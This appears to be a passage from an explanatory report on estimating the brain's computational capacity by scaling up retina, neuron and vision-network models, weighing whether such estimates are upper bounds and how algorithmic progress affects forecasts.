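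> 1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Later models predict the signals that leave the retina. These signals are spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the fibres of the retinal ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network in 2019 to predict spikes from salamander cells, and Batty and colleagues trained a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier steps) in 2017 on primate cells. Carlsmith scaled both up to a million ganglion cells, then to the whole brain:

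| Basis | Task | FLOP/s per ganglion cell | Whole retina (FLOP/s) | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | Detect edges and motion | 10³ | 10⁹ | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019 | Predict salamander spikes | 10⁷ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁹ |
| Batty and colleagues, 2017 | Predict primate spikes | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷–10²⁰ |

The whole-brain ranges are wide because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses.

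The newer figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's, but they are for a harder task, predicting spikes rather than detecting edges, so they don't show that software became less efficient. The task is harder partly because of the timing. Batty and colleagues' network makes about 1,200 predictions a second, one every 0.83 milliseconds, while Moravec assumed ten detections a second. That accounts for a factor of 120. The other factor of about 1,000 arises because each prediction takes roughly 100,000 FLOP, compared with 100 calculations for each detection. The network's first layer, which takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels, uses about nine tenths of those FLOP.

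Moravec's figure also leaves out much of what the retina does. The retina adapts to changes in light, anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Carlsmith is still somewhat surprised that these extra functions would raise the computation required by four or five orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith's method of scaling up the newer models may explain part of the rise. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but each additional cell adds computation only in the last layer. Dividing the total among the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment gives about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith instead assumed 2,500 cells, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. This choice changes the retina estimate 200-fold, and he says he is unsure what the right number is. For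 Batty and colleagues' network, he assumed one cell per network, although the design shares its layers across cells, so his estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s may be much too high.

Neither group needed to keep its network small. Carlsmith points out that EfficientNet-B2, run ten times a second, uses about as much computation as the salamander network. But EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, 60 times as many as the salamander network's 50-by-50 input, and probably detects edges in the process of identifying the object.

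Simpler retina models can also do well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a model that applies a single filter to the picture, followed by one nonlinear step. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.8 with cells' responses to a natural film, while the cells' responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.9 with each other. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report a correlation above 0.7 for their network, where the limit was 0.8. These scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different cells and pictures. When Batty and colleagues tested simple filter models on their own data, the recurrent networks did consistently better. Measuring a saving would require a model that needs less computation but matches one of the large networks on the same recordings.

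### A simulated neuron for a thousandth of the computation

Later researchers did make that comparison for one kind of neuron. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the behaviour of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex. They used a detailed computer simulation of the cell, not recordings from a living one. The network receives the spikes arriving at 1,278 inputs and predicts whether the simulated cell will fire in each millisecond.

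Their network had seven layers with 128 channels each. Every layer combines 35 milliseconds of signals at each step, so Carlsmith counts 5.7 million multiply-accumulates in the first layer (1,278 × 35 × 128) and 3.4 million in the other six combined. At 1,000 steps a second, that is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, well above any estimate from vision networks. Carlsmith didn't treat this as strong evidence, in part because a smaller network might do the same job.

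Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, using the same simulated data and standard, an AUC of 0.991. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher firing score to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. Spieler and colleagues call their model ELM, and a variant Branch-ELM. The table also includes the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a classic, simple model of a neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

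| Model | Weights | AUC | FLOP/s for one cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | at least 0.991 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| ELM | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 10⁸ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | at least 0.991 | 2 × 10⁷ |

The figures in the last column are rough calculations, except in Beniaguev and colleagues' row. The other models use each weight about once per millisecond, so the number of weights is close to the number of multiply-accumulates per millisecond. Branch-ELM also updates a few thousand input signals at each step, and the table allows for this.

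Most of the saving comes from how ELM stores information about past inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues' network has no memory, so each layer must combine information from many past milliseconds at every step. ELM has about 20 memory units whose values fade at different rates. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer updates these values using the current input and the existing values. Spieler and colleagues found that accuracy fell without the hidden layer or with fewer than 10 to 20 memory units.

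Branch-ELM cuts the number of weights by about another factor of seven by copying the branching shape of a neuron's dendrites, which receive its inputs. The model first adds up neighbouring inputs on each of 45 branches, so its hidden layer processes 45 numbers instead of 1,278. This works only if the inputs added together are neighbours, and the model's accuracy dropped when the researchers ignored the order of the inputs.

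The result fits an argument that Carlsmith attributes to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. If each branch mostly adds up its inputs and then applies one nonlinear operation, branches shouldn't add much to the computation needed to model a neuron. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches takes 1,010 FLOP per step. Adding ten branches raises that to 1,120.

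The computation needed to meet this fixed standard therefore fell by a factor of roughly 1,000 from 2020 to 2023, halving every four months. That is much faster than any decline on ImageNet, but it is based on only two models, and the first was poorly suited to the task. As with VGG-16 on ImageNet, an inefficient starting point makes the later saving look larger. Compared with the LSTM, an existing design, Branch-ELM needs about 20 to 30 times less computation.

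The standard has weaknesses too. It tests a simulation with artificial inputs, and nobody knows whether a model must match a cell's spikes with an AUC of 0.991 to do the brain's work. The leaky integrate-and-fire model falls well short of that score but uses about a seventh of Branch-ELM's computation. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds networks out of ELM neurons and varies the number of memory units separately from the number of neurons. Experiments like this can test how much detail inside each neuron helps with a task.

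The saving was smaller for a second simulated cell, where it was measured in running time. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) replaces a detailed model of a neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with a single compartment and a small neural network. The replacement closely matched the cell's voltage and ran up to ten times faster.

Replacing Beniaguev and colleagues' network with ELM lowers the result of Carlsmith's calculation for 10¹¹ neurons from 2 × 10²¹ to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and using Branch-ELM lowers it to about 2 × 10¹⁸. The Branch-ELM figure is still 20 times the top of the range he finds plausible from modelling neurons and synapses. But the calculation treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell with over a thousand inputs, whereas most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex and much smaller.

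## Are these estimates upper bounds on the computation needed?

The computation a network uses is an upper bound on the computation needed for its task. Scaling that amount up gives an upper bound for the whole brain only if two further assumptions about the brain are true, and nobody has shown that either one is. The scaled-up estimate can therefore be too low, even if most of the network's operations are unnecessary.

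The argument for an upper bound has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that does a task with C FLOP/s proves that C is enough for the task.
2. The least computation that could do the task is therefore at most C, and the lowest known cost can only fall as people find better programs.
3. The task represents a known share of a brain region's work.
4. The rest of the brain costs no more to match, neuron for neuron, than this task does.
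5. So dividing C by the task share and scaling up gives enough computation to match the whole brain.

Premises 1 and 2 are about software and are secure. The conclusion may not hold if either of the premises about the brain, 3 and 4, is wrong.

### What a working program proves

To prove that some amount of computation is enough for a task, we need only one program that does the task with that amount. EfficientNet-B2 labels ten photographs a second with about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so that much is enough to match its ImageNet score at that speed, regardless of what neuroscientists discover.

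The proof covers only that score, though. Carlsmith's middle allowance of 100 brings the figure to 10¹² FLOP/s, which is enough for what BiT-L does. His high allowance of 1,000 exceeds any network he names, so no working program supports it.

He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge. Suppose the only bridge across the river contains 100,000 bricks. Then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, and the minimum is no higher than that. But counting the bricks in one bridge doesn't tell the builder how few a better design would need. For programs, the same reasoning gives:

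> least possible cost ≤ lowest known cost today ≤ lowest known cost a year ago

The least computation known to be enough for a task can't rise, because older programs still work. For matching AlexNet's score, it fell 65-fold between 2012 and 2021. The minimum possible computation for a task is fixed, and for AlexNet's score it is still unknown.

Proving that a task requires some amount of computation is much harder than showing that the amount is enough, because the proof has to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith notes this asymmetry and says that none of his four methods gives the minimum. In a shorter summary of his report, he adds that the minimum could be lower than all of his estimates. Finding it would mean working out the theoretical limits of efficient programming, which he leaves as a separate and difficult project.

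Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to do at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If so, no program could do those tasks with much less computation than the brain's capacity. Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim.

### If the task share is wrong

Carlsmith's low case shows how the third premise can keep an estimate from being an upper bound. In that case, Carlsmith assumes that naming objects takes 10% of the visual cortex's capacity and gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

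If the true share is 1%, matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The original estimate would be ten times too low, even though the network, its score and its operation count were all correct.

An upper bound therefore requires the smallest credible share. The smallest share Carlsmith uses is 1% of V1, which he considers reasonably conservative. He argues that the share must be fairly large because researchers can see similarities between image networks and the visual cortex even with coarse tools like brain scans and electrodes.

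This argument is suggestive at best. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that simple models explain about 30% of the variation in V1's activity, but that a trivial observation about a computer can explain half the variation in its transistors. A network could therefore match some of V1's activity without doing much of what V1 does. Carlsmith also doubts that a smallest credible share exists. In his comparison of the wheelbarrow with the horse's legs, he isn't sure that "surely at least a millionth" is a sensible answer.

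The visual cortex does more than name objects. When a mouse runs through a virtual maze, its V1 neurons respond differently to identical scenes depending on where the mouse thinks it is. V1 also fills in missing steps when a moving pattern has gaps. The visual cortex keeps learning too, while a typical image network's weights stay fixed after training.

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) partly answers the point about learning. Each animal has to learn for itself, but a large computer at the factory can train a program once, and each robot can then run a copy on a modest processor. This works for skills that the robot can acquire in advance, but not for tasks that include learning, such as recognising a stranger an hour after meeting her. An upper bound on the computation needed for everything a brain can do has to include those tasks as well.

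### If the rest of the brain costs more

Nearly all of a whole-brain estimate comes from extrapolation. In Carlsmith's middle case, the network itself accounts for 10¹⁰ FLOP/s out of a total of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, or between a hundred-thousandth and a millionth. Suppose that matching people at the task takes C FLOP/s and that the task occupies a share s of the brain's neurons. Then:

> estimate = C ÷ s
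>
> actual requirement = C + cost of matching everything else

The estimate is high enough only if everything else the brain does needs no more computation per neuron than the task does. Because s is tiny (0.01% to 0.1% in the middle case), everything else accounts for almost all of the computation required. If it needs ten times as much per neuron as the task, the estimate is almost exactly ten times too low.

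A pocket calculator shows how badly this can go wrong. Moravec puts people's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS. One MIPS is a million instructions a second, so people manage less than one instruction a second, and a calculator that does one operation a second beats them. Suppose that mental arithmetic takes up 1% of the brain. The functional method then gives a whole-brain figure of:

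> 1 FLOP/s ÷ 0.01 = 100 FLOP/s

If mental arithmetic used only a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons, the estimate would be a million FLOP/s, which is still far too low. At ten images a second, that leaves 100,000 operations per image, too few even to add up the roughly 150,000 numbers that a typical image network takes as input.

The amount of computation a calculator uses is an upper bound on the computation needed for arithmetic. It doesn't measure the brain's computing power, because the brain uses a huge number of neurons for each arithmetic operation and does many other things that take far more computation to match. For the same reason, a more efficient calculator is no reason to lower an estimate of the brain's computing power.

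Defenders of the functional method can reply that arithmetic is a poor example. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the 1998 paper, Moravec argues that early AI researchers made a giant mistake by trying to get intelligence from only the conscious surface of thought. He says most of our intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second. Vision is mostly unconscious and, unlike arithmetic, close to what the brain evolved to do. If the brain is unusually efficient at vision, a vision program should need more computation per neuron than most other programs, as premise 4 requires.

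This makes vision a much better starting point than arithmetic, but the computation needed also varies widely between visual tasks. A network that marks the positions of several objects needs 300 times as many operations as one that names a single object.

The functional method also probably favours tasks that need little computation, because it can use only tasks at which machines already do about as well as people, and machines tend to match people first on less demanding tasks. Moravec's own history of computer vision fits this. A 1-MIPS computer could follow a white line, and a 100-MIPS computer could follow a road. He expected coarse three-dimensional awareness of a scene to take 1,000 MIPS and finding objects in clutter to take 10,000. Someone who scaled up from line-following in the 1970s would have started from a task that, by his figures, needed 10,000 times less computation than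 finding objects in clutter.

### Is the retina typical?

Starting from the retina avoids part of the task-share problem, because researchers know much more about what the retina does. The fourth premise still has to hold, and Carlsmith lists several reasons why the rest of the brain might be harder to match. The retina has fewer connections between its cells and fewer feedback loops. It is also probably less plastic, meaning its connections change less with experience. He finds this difference especially important, since matching a region that learns may take extra computation.

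Anders Sandberg, who has written on simulating brains, raised a similar objection in 1998. He argued that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform, so scaling up from it could introduce a large bias. Moravec replied that this bias would make his estimate too high. He argued that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision matters so much for survival. The neuroscientist Markus Meister also told Carlsmith that the retina isn't especially simple compared with other neural circuits.

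If Moravec is right, the retina gives a safe upper bound once the estimate covers all of the retina's functions. His figure covers only edges and motion. It also comes to only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron in the brain, which Moravec says probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron. He intends the figure for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons. Some circuits may be hard to reproduce this way. For example, neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second.

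The fourth premise also depends on how we measure the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first scaled up his estimate for the retina by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. Both calculations used the same programs for detecting edges and motion. The larger figure is the safer choice for an upper bound.

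Scaling up an estimate for the visual cortex by neuron count may leave a margin for error. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most of these are small cells with comparatively few synapses (connections to other neurons), so they may take little computation to match. If they took none, the remaining 17 billion neurons could each take five times as much computation as a neuron in the visual cortex, and the estimate would still be high enough.

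But V1 also packs its neurons more tightly than other parts of the cortex. If larger neurons do more computation, as Moravec assumed when he switched to volume, neurons elsewhere in the cortex could take more computation to match than those in V1. The cerebellum gives the estimate a margin of safety of up to a factor of five, but the larger neurons elsewhere in the cortex may reduce it.

### Chess, memory and a range of tasks

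Moravec supports his retina estimate with two other calculations, one of which comes from chess. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec rates its chips as equal to 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS he estimates for the brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30.

The 1/30 is just the ratio of the two numbers he is comparing. He has no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. An efficiency of 1/3 would put the brain at 10¹³ instructions a second, and 1/300 would put it at about 10¹⁵. Neither seems obviously less plausible than 1/30.

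Comparing chess with arithmetic also makes the fourth premise look less plausible. At Deep Blue's speed, matching a champion at chess takes 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, while matching a person at arithmetic takes less than one. Even if arithmetic used a single neuron and chess used all 86 billion, scaling up from chess would give a whole-brain estimate at least 35 times higher than scaling up from arithmetic. Deep Blue's speed is only an upper bound on what chess requires, so a more efficient chess program would shrink this gap.

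Moravec's other calculation uses memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. This method avoids guessing a task's share of the brain, but the ratio reflects what people want from computers. Moravec says customers keep it steady by choosing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory, and machines with other purposes depart from it. A time-lapse security camera, for example, stores many megabytes for each MIPS. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about how much computation the brain's tasks need.

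Drexler makes a stronger case by using several tasks. Besides speech recognition, Carlsmith reports Drexler's calculation for Google's translation software, which uses 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. Drexler supposes that translation takes 1% of the brain, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Across all his comparisons, a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 10 to 1,000 times as powerful as the brain. He concludes that such a computer probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity.

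The brain would exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only if Drexler were wrong by more than a factor of 10 in every comparison, and by more than 1,000 in some, so one bad guess about one task wouldn't overturn the estimate. But the comparisons may share an error, because they all use tasks that software had nearly mastered by 2019 and rely on Drexler's judgment of how much of the brain each task uses. If the remaining tasks take machines much more computation, adding more of the mastered ones wouldn't reveal it. The agreement between the comparisons is good evidence that the estimates don't depend on one unusual program, but weaker evidence that the unmeasured part of the brain takes no more computation to match.

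### Two ways to read a tenfold fall

Suppose a new network matches a benchmark with a tenth of the computation previously needed. The visual cortex's work may take less computation to match than people thought, or the benchmark may capture less of that work than they thought, in which case the task share should be smaller. The table shows both possibilities for Carlsmith's middle case, with his allowance kept at 100.

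| | Before the fall | The work is cheaper | The benchmark captures less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP/s for the task, with allowance | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Task share | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Visual cortex (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |

If the benchmark captures a smaller share of what the brain does than was assumed, the whole-brain estimate stays the same only because two changes cancel. With the correct share of 0.1%, the old network would have given an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the original estimate was ten times too low for the software it was based on.

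The task share is a fact about the brain, so a better program doesn't change it. But a program that needs surprisingly little computation can be a good reason to revise a guess about the share. If a task that seemed to need a large part of the visual cortex turns out to need very little arithmetic, it may represent less of the cortex's work than we thought.

Both explanations can be partly right. Suppose someone is equally unsure, on a logarithmic scale, about the task share and about how much computation it takes to match a neuron's work. They then learn that the task needs ten times less computation than they expected. With no other evidence, it makes sense to divide both guesses by the square root of ten, so the whole-brain estimate falls about 3.2-fold instead of tenfold. Someone who had expected the saving has no reason to change either guess.

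Where the savings come from can help distinguish the two explanations. Merging a network's parallel branches after training reduces the number of operations without changing any output. Shrinking the input to 106 by 106 pixels also saves operations, but it discards detail that people can see. If the network still scores about as well on ImageNet, the benchmark probably doesn't test much of what the visual cortex does with fine detail.

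A more direct test would compare the old and new networks on altered photographs, depth and motion. If the network that uses less computation does as well on all of them, the work itself probably takes less computation to match. If it does worse, the benchmark captures less of that work. The success of small networks at predicting recordings from the visual cortex weakly favours the first explanation.

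Researchers could also try to measure the share in the brain itself, from how much of the visual cortex's signalling goes into recognising objects. That share wouldn't depend on any network, so a network that needed less computation would lower the whole-brain estimate proportionally, if the allowance didn't change.

### Counting parts instead of scaling up a task

The mechanistic method doesn't need a task share, because it counts the operations for modelling every neuron and synapse. A model that reproduced everything relevant in the brain would do all of the brain's tasks, so the computation it used would be an upper bound on the computation needed. But it is difficult to choose how much detail to model.

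Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, the graphics processor that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors (tiny electronic switches), and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

> 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ ticks a second × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

This figure is 200,000 times what the chip can do. It is a correct upper bound but a nearly useless one, because most of the transistors' activity only helps carry out a much smaller number of arithmetic operations.

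Counting neurons and synapses could overestimate the computation needed in the same way. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Some of the duplication may exist because single neurons are unreliable, a problem digital computers don't have.

A mechanistic estimate can also be too low. If the model leaves out something the brain needs for its tasks, it won't be able to do them, however many neurons it includes. Carlsmith says this method could easily produce an underestimate if we don't know whether the model can do the tasks. The functional method avoids this problem by using a program that has been shown to do a task, but that task is only a small part of what the brain does.

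### No single "equivalent" number

Even a proven upper bound wouldn't give the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. In another version of his bridge example, Carlsmith supposes the old bridge is steel and asks how many bricks it is equivalent to. The question has no answer until someone says what the comparison is for. A builder might want the fewest bricks needed to span the river, or the number needed to copy the steel bridge's design.

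The same ambiguity arises even with a computer we understand completely. Suppose a V100 runs AlexNet at the chip's full 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, with no delays for memory. It would label about 70,000 photographs a second. MicroNet could match that speed and accuracy with about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Discovering MicroNet therefore lowers the best estimate of the computation the task requires, but the chip running AlexNet still performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

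Someone could instead ask for the least computation needed to do the brain's tasks in a brain-like way. Carlsmith finds no principled way to decide how brain-like is enough, and the estimate changes with that choice. A program might have to copy every ion channel (the tiny gates that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane), or only the division of labour between the brain's two halves.

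He considers one other definition promising, the least FLOP/s that would be enough for any useful task a perfectly skilled programmer could get the machine to do. For a V100 this is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s whatever program the chip is running, so a more efficient vision network wouldn't change the figure. To apply the definition to the brain, someone would first have to decide what counts as programming a brain. Teaching a person through speech and reading might count, and so might changing the cells directly, as long as the brain doesn't become a different device.

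## How far can the estimates still fall, and what should forecasts assume?

Nobody knows how far estimates of the brain's computing power can still fall, because nobody has proved that recognising images takes more than a trivial amount of computation. The future pace is also uncertain. Language models have gained efficiency faster than vision networks, but much of that gain seems to appear only in very large training runs. A forecast can combine a brain estimate with later algorithmic progress, as long as it counts each year's progress only once. In the example below, counting six years of progress twice makes the result 28 times too low.

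### Why vision has no known floor

A mathematician can prove that a task needs some minimum amount of computation only if the task is stated exactly, as sorting can be. Three items can stand in six orders. Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can tell apart at most four orders. Any program that sorts by comparing pairs therefore needs at least three comparisons for some lists of three.

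Image recognition has no exact statement of this kind. Nobody can write down exactly which pixel patterns show a malamute, and a network can match AlexNet's score while getting a fifth of the photographs wrong. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, note that machine learning is hard to analyze with the usual mathematical methods for algorithms. They measure how much computation has been used in practice to reach a fixed result, which shows how far that amount has fallen but doesn't give a lower limit.

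The only obvious floor is weak. A typical input picture contains about 150,000 numbers, so a program that uses each of them at least once needs about 150,000 operations. MicroNet matches AlexNet with 22 million FLOP, roughly 150 times as many. But even this floor depends on how much of the picture a program can ignore. TinyNet-E uses only about 34,000 numbers per picture and still scores higher than AlexNet.

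Progress on problems that can be stated exactly gives some idea of what to expect. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 study of 113 well-known computer science problems. About half had improved very little since their first algorithms, 30 to 43% had improved at least as fast as Moore's law, and 14% had improved dramatically. Later work found that about half of the problems already have algorithms whose computing needs grow as slowly as possible with input size.

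Li et al. surveyed 118 problems to find out how much computation a program can save by accepting a slightly wrong answer. The saving is substantial for about 20% of the problems, and sometimes enormous. Finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, but a method that guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the shortest can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

Image networks also give approximate answers, so this record is a reason not to assume that the number of operations they need will keep halving forever. But it doesn't show how low that number can go, because these studies look at how the number of operations grows with input size and ignore constant factors. A program that did the same job on the same size of picture with 65 times fewer operations could count as no improvement. All the reductions for vision in the whole-brain estimates are of this constant-factor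 kind.

### What stored knowledge requires

A program that recognises thousands of things has to store something about each of them, so storage might seem to limit how far the estimates can fall. If the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and each stores about 5 bits, it could hold 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes.

It is unclear how much of that capacity holds knowledge. One man, Kim Peek, is said to have memorised about 9,000 books. At a megabyte each, they come to 9 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the total. He also knew how to see, talk and find his way around, which may take far more storage than the books. But synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses, while a computer can store it once and fetch it each time.

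The amount of information a program must store constrains its memory more directly than its FLOP/s. In an ordinary network, each weight takes part in at least one multiplication for every input. If a network held 125 terabytes of one-byte weights and used them all ten times a second, it would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But a program could need fewer FLOP/s if it used only the weights relevant to each task, since recognising a cup, for example, shouldn't require knowledge of tax law.

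Some language models already work this way. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into sections called experts and uses only a few for each piece of text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the prices of openly available models that answer hard science questions. Mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest at moderate and high accuracy, while ordinary ones were cheaper at the lowest accuracy. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so the design may not explain the whole difference. Still, a program can store much more than it uses at once, so the size of its memory doesn't set a firm minimum for its computation.

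### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Evolution may have already found a way to do the brain's tasks with close to the fewest possible operations. If so, software can't use far fewer operations than the brain does. People who take this view usually argue from energy.

At body temperature, physics requires at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information. A switch that uses only this much fails about half the time, and a reliable one needs closer to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. On a simple model of wiring, a signal has to pay that price again for each nanometre it travels, because a nanometre is about the size of the smallest possible electronic part. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the minimum power is:

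> 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits a second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

The brain runs on about 20 watts, some of which keeps its cells alive, so by this calculation it has little room to improve.

Synapses give a similar result. Suppose a synapse multiplies by letting through charged particles, which cross at random. Its precision then grows only with the square root of the number of particles, so telling 256 levels apart takes about 256², or 65,000 particles. At about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per particle, one multiplication uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain may do 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these a second, which would take 0.1 to 1 watt.

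The wiring model isn't a strict law, however. Ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres of copper, using about 4 to 10 watts at the two ends. This is 10⁻²⁰ joules or less per bit per nanometre, at most a tenth of the energy assumed in the calculation. If the true minimum is lower than the model assumes, the brain is further from the minimum than the calculation suggests.

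A larger problem is that energy per signal doesn't determine how many signals a task needs. Even a chip as energy-efficient as physics allows would waste most of its work if it ran AlexNet instead of MicroNet. The brain could likewise have very efficient hardware and still run wasteful algorithms.

Defenders of the brain's efficiency argue that it takes few unnecessary steps in vision. People recognise objects within a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next. Networks trained on photographs also tend to learn filters like those in V1, which suggests that evolution and engineering arrived at the same good solution. Defenders accept that the brain is inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

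Both points are weaker evidence about the number of operations. A calculation can have few steps but an enormous number of operations in each. Similar filters don't prove that a design is efficient either, since "Searching for MobileNetV3" found that half the filters in the network's first layer could be dropped.

The argument that software could need less computation than the brain starts from the brain's slowness. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, while a processor does billions of steps in that time. Sometimes a program can save a great deal of work by doing more steps one after another. For example, a computer needs a huge table of stored answers to find the sine of an angle almost instantly, but it can use a short formula if it has time for a few hundred steps. If some method of recognising objects needs few operations but a thousand steps in sequence, a computer could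 use it, but the brain would be too slow.

The brain may also need many copies of what a computer could do once, because synapses often fail to pass on a signal and cells die. Groups of about ten neighbouring synapses may act together as a single switch, in which case counting each synapse separately overstates the work about tenfold. It is unknown how much of this duplication a program could remove, because some of it may help the brain learn from little data.

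*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming graphics card from January 2023 could run a program as capable as a brilliant person, after a few years of work on making the program efficient. The card does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the post treats 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that graphics cards reach such speeds only when multiplying large blocks of numbers with few zeros. Most of the brain's connections are silent at any moment, so a card that copied the brain's wiring would waste much of its arithmetic on them. This is a good objection to a direct copy, but a program that worked differently wouldn't have to share the brain's pattern of activity.

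The energy argument is therefore better evidence that the brain performs around 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second than that software needs at least that many to match it. Because neurons are slow and unreliable, software could plausibly need fewer, but nobody has yet shown how many fewer for any task as broad as vision.

### Training language models

Most recent measurements of algorithmic progress come from language models. Ho, Besiroglu and their co-workers used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation relating how well a model predicts the next piece of text to its size, training data and year. They found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is about twice as fast as the 16-month halving time measured at AlexNet's score.

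But the pace may depend heavily on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, its researchers trained small models and removed or replaced one improvement at a time. Together, the improvements made training less than 10 times more efficient. Published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test raised the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

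Multiplying the individual savings would also have overstated the total, giving 21.7-fold instead of the 7.9-fold that the improvements saved when used together.

Most of the missing gain may come from the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced the LSTM. At an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. At a harder target it needed 29 times less. If each design's avoidable error falls as a power of training compute, the saving grows as:

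> saving = constant × compute^(1 − a/b)

Here a describes how quickly the LSTM improves with more computation, and b does the same for the transformer. If a were three quarters of b, ten thousand times as much computation would make the saving ten times larger, even without any new discoveries.

The trend in training compute among notable models reaches about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. Extending the effect to that scale gives a total saving of 3,360-fold, including a 352-fold saving from the switch to transformers. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the result is sensitive to how quickly the LSTM improves.

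At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total saving over ten years might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. Training a network to AlexNet's score takes between about 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the vision measurements come from fairly small training runs too. The faster rate for language may therefore be due more to the scale of the training runs than to language itself.

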